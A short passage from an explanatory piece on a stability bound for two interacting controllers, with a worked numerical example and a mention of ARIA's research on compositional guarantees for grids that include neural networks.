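$$x \le \frac{1}{1-ab}.$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the deviation stays below about 5.3. With $a = b = 1.1$, the argument gives no bound, and the two controllers may amplify each other's errors indefinitely.

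Control theorists have known such results for decades. ARIA's theorists are looking for versions that also cover random events, unknown probabilities and neural networks within one system. With such a theorem, a grid operator could replace one company's controller without verifying the whole grid again.
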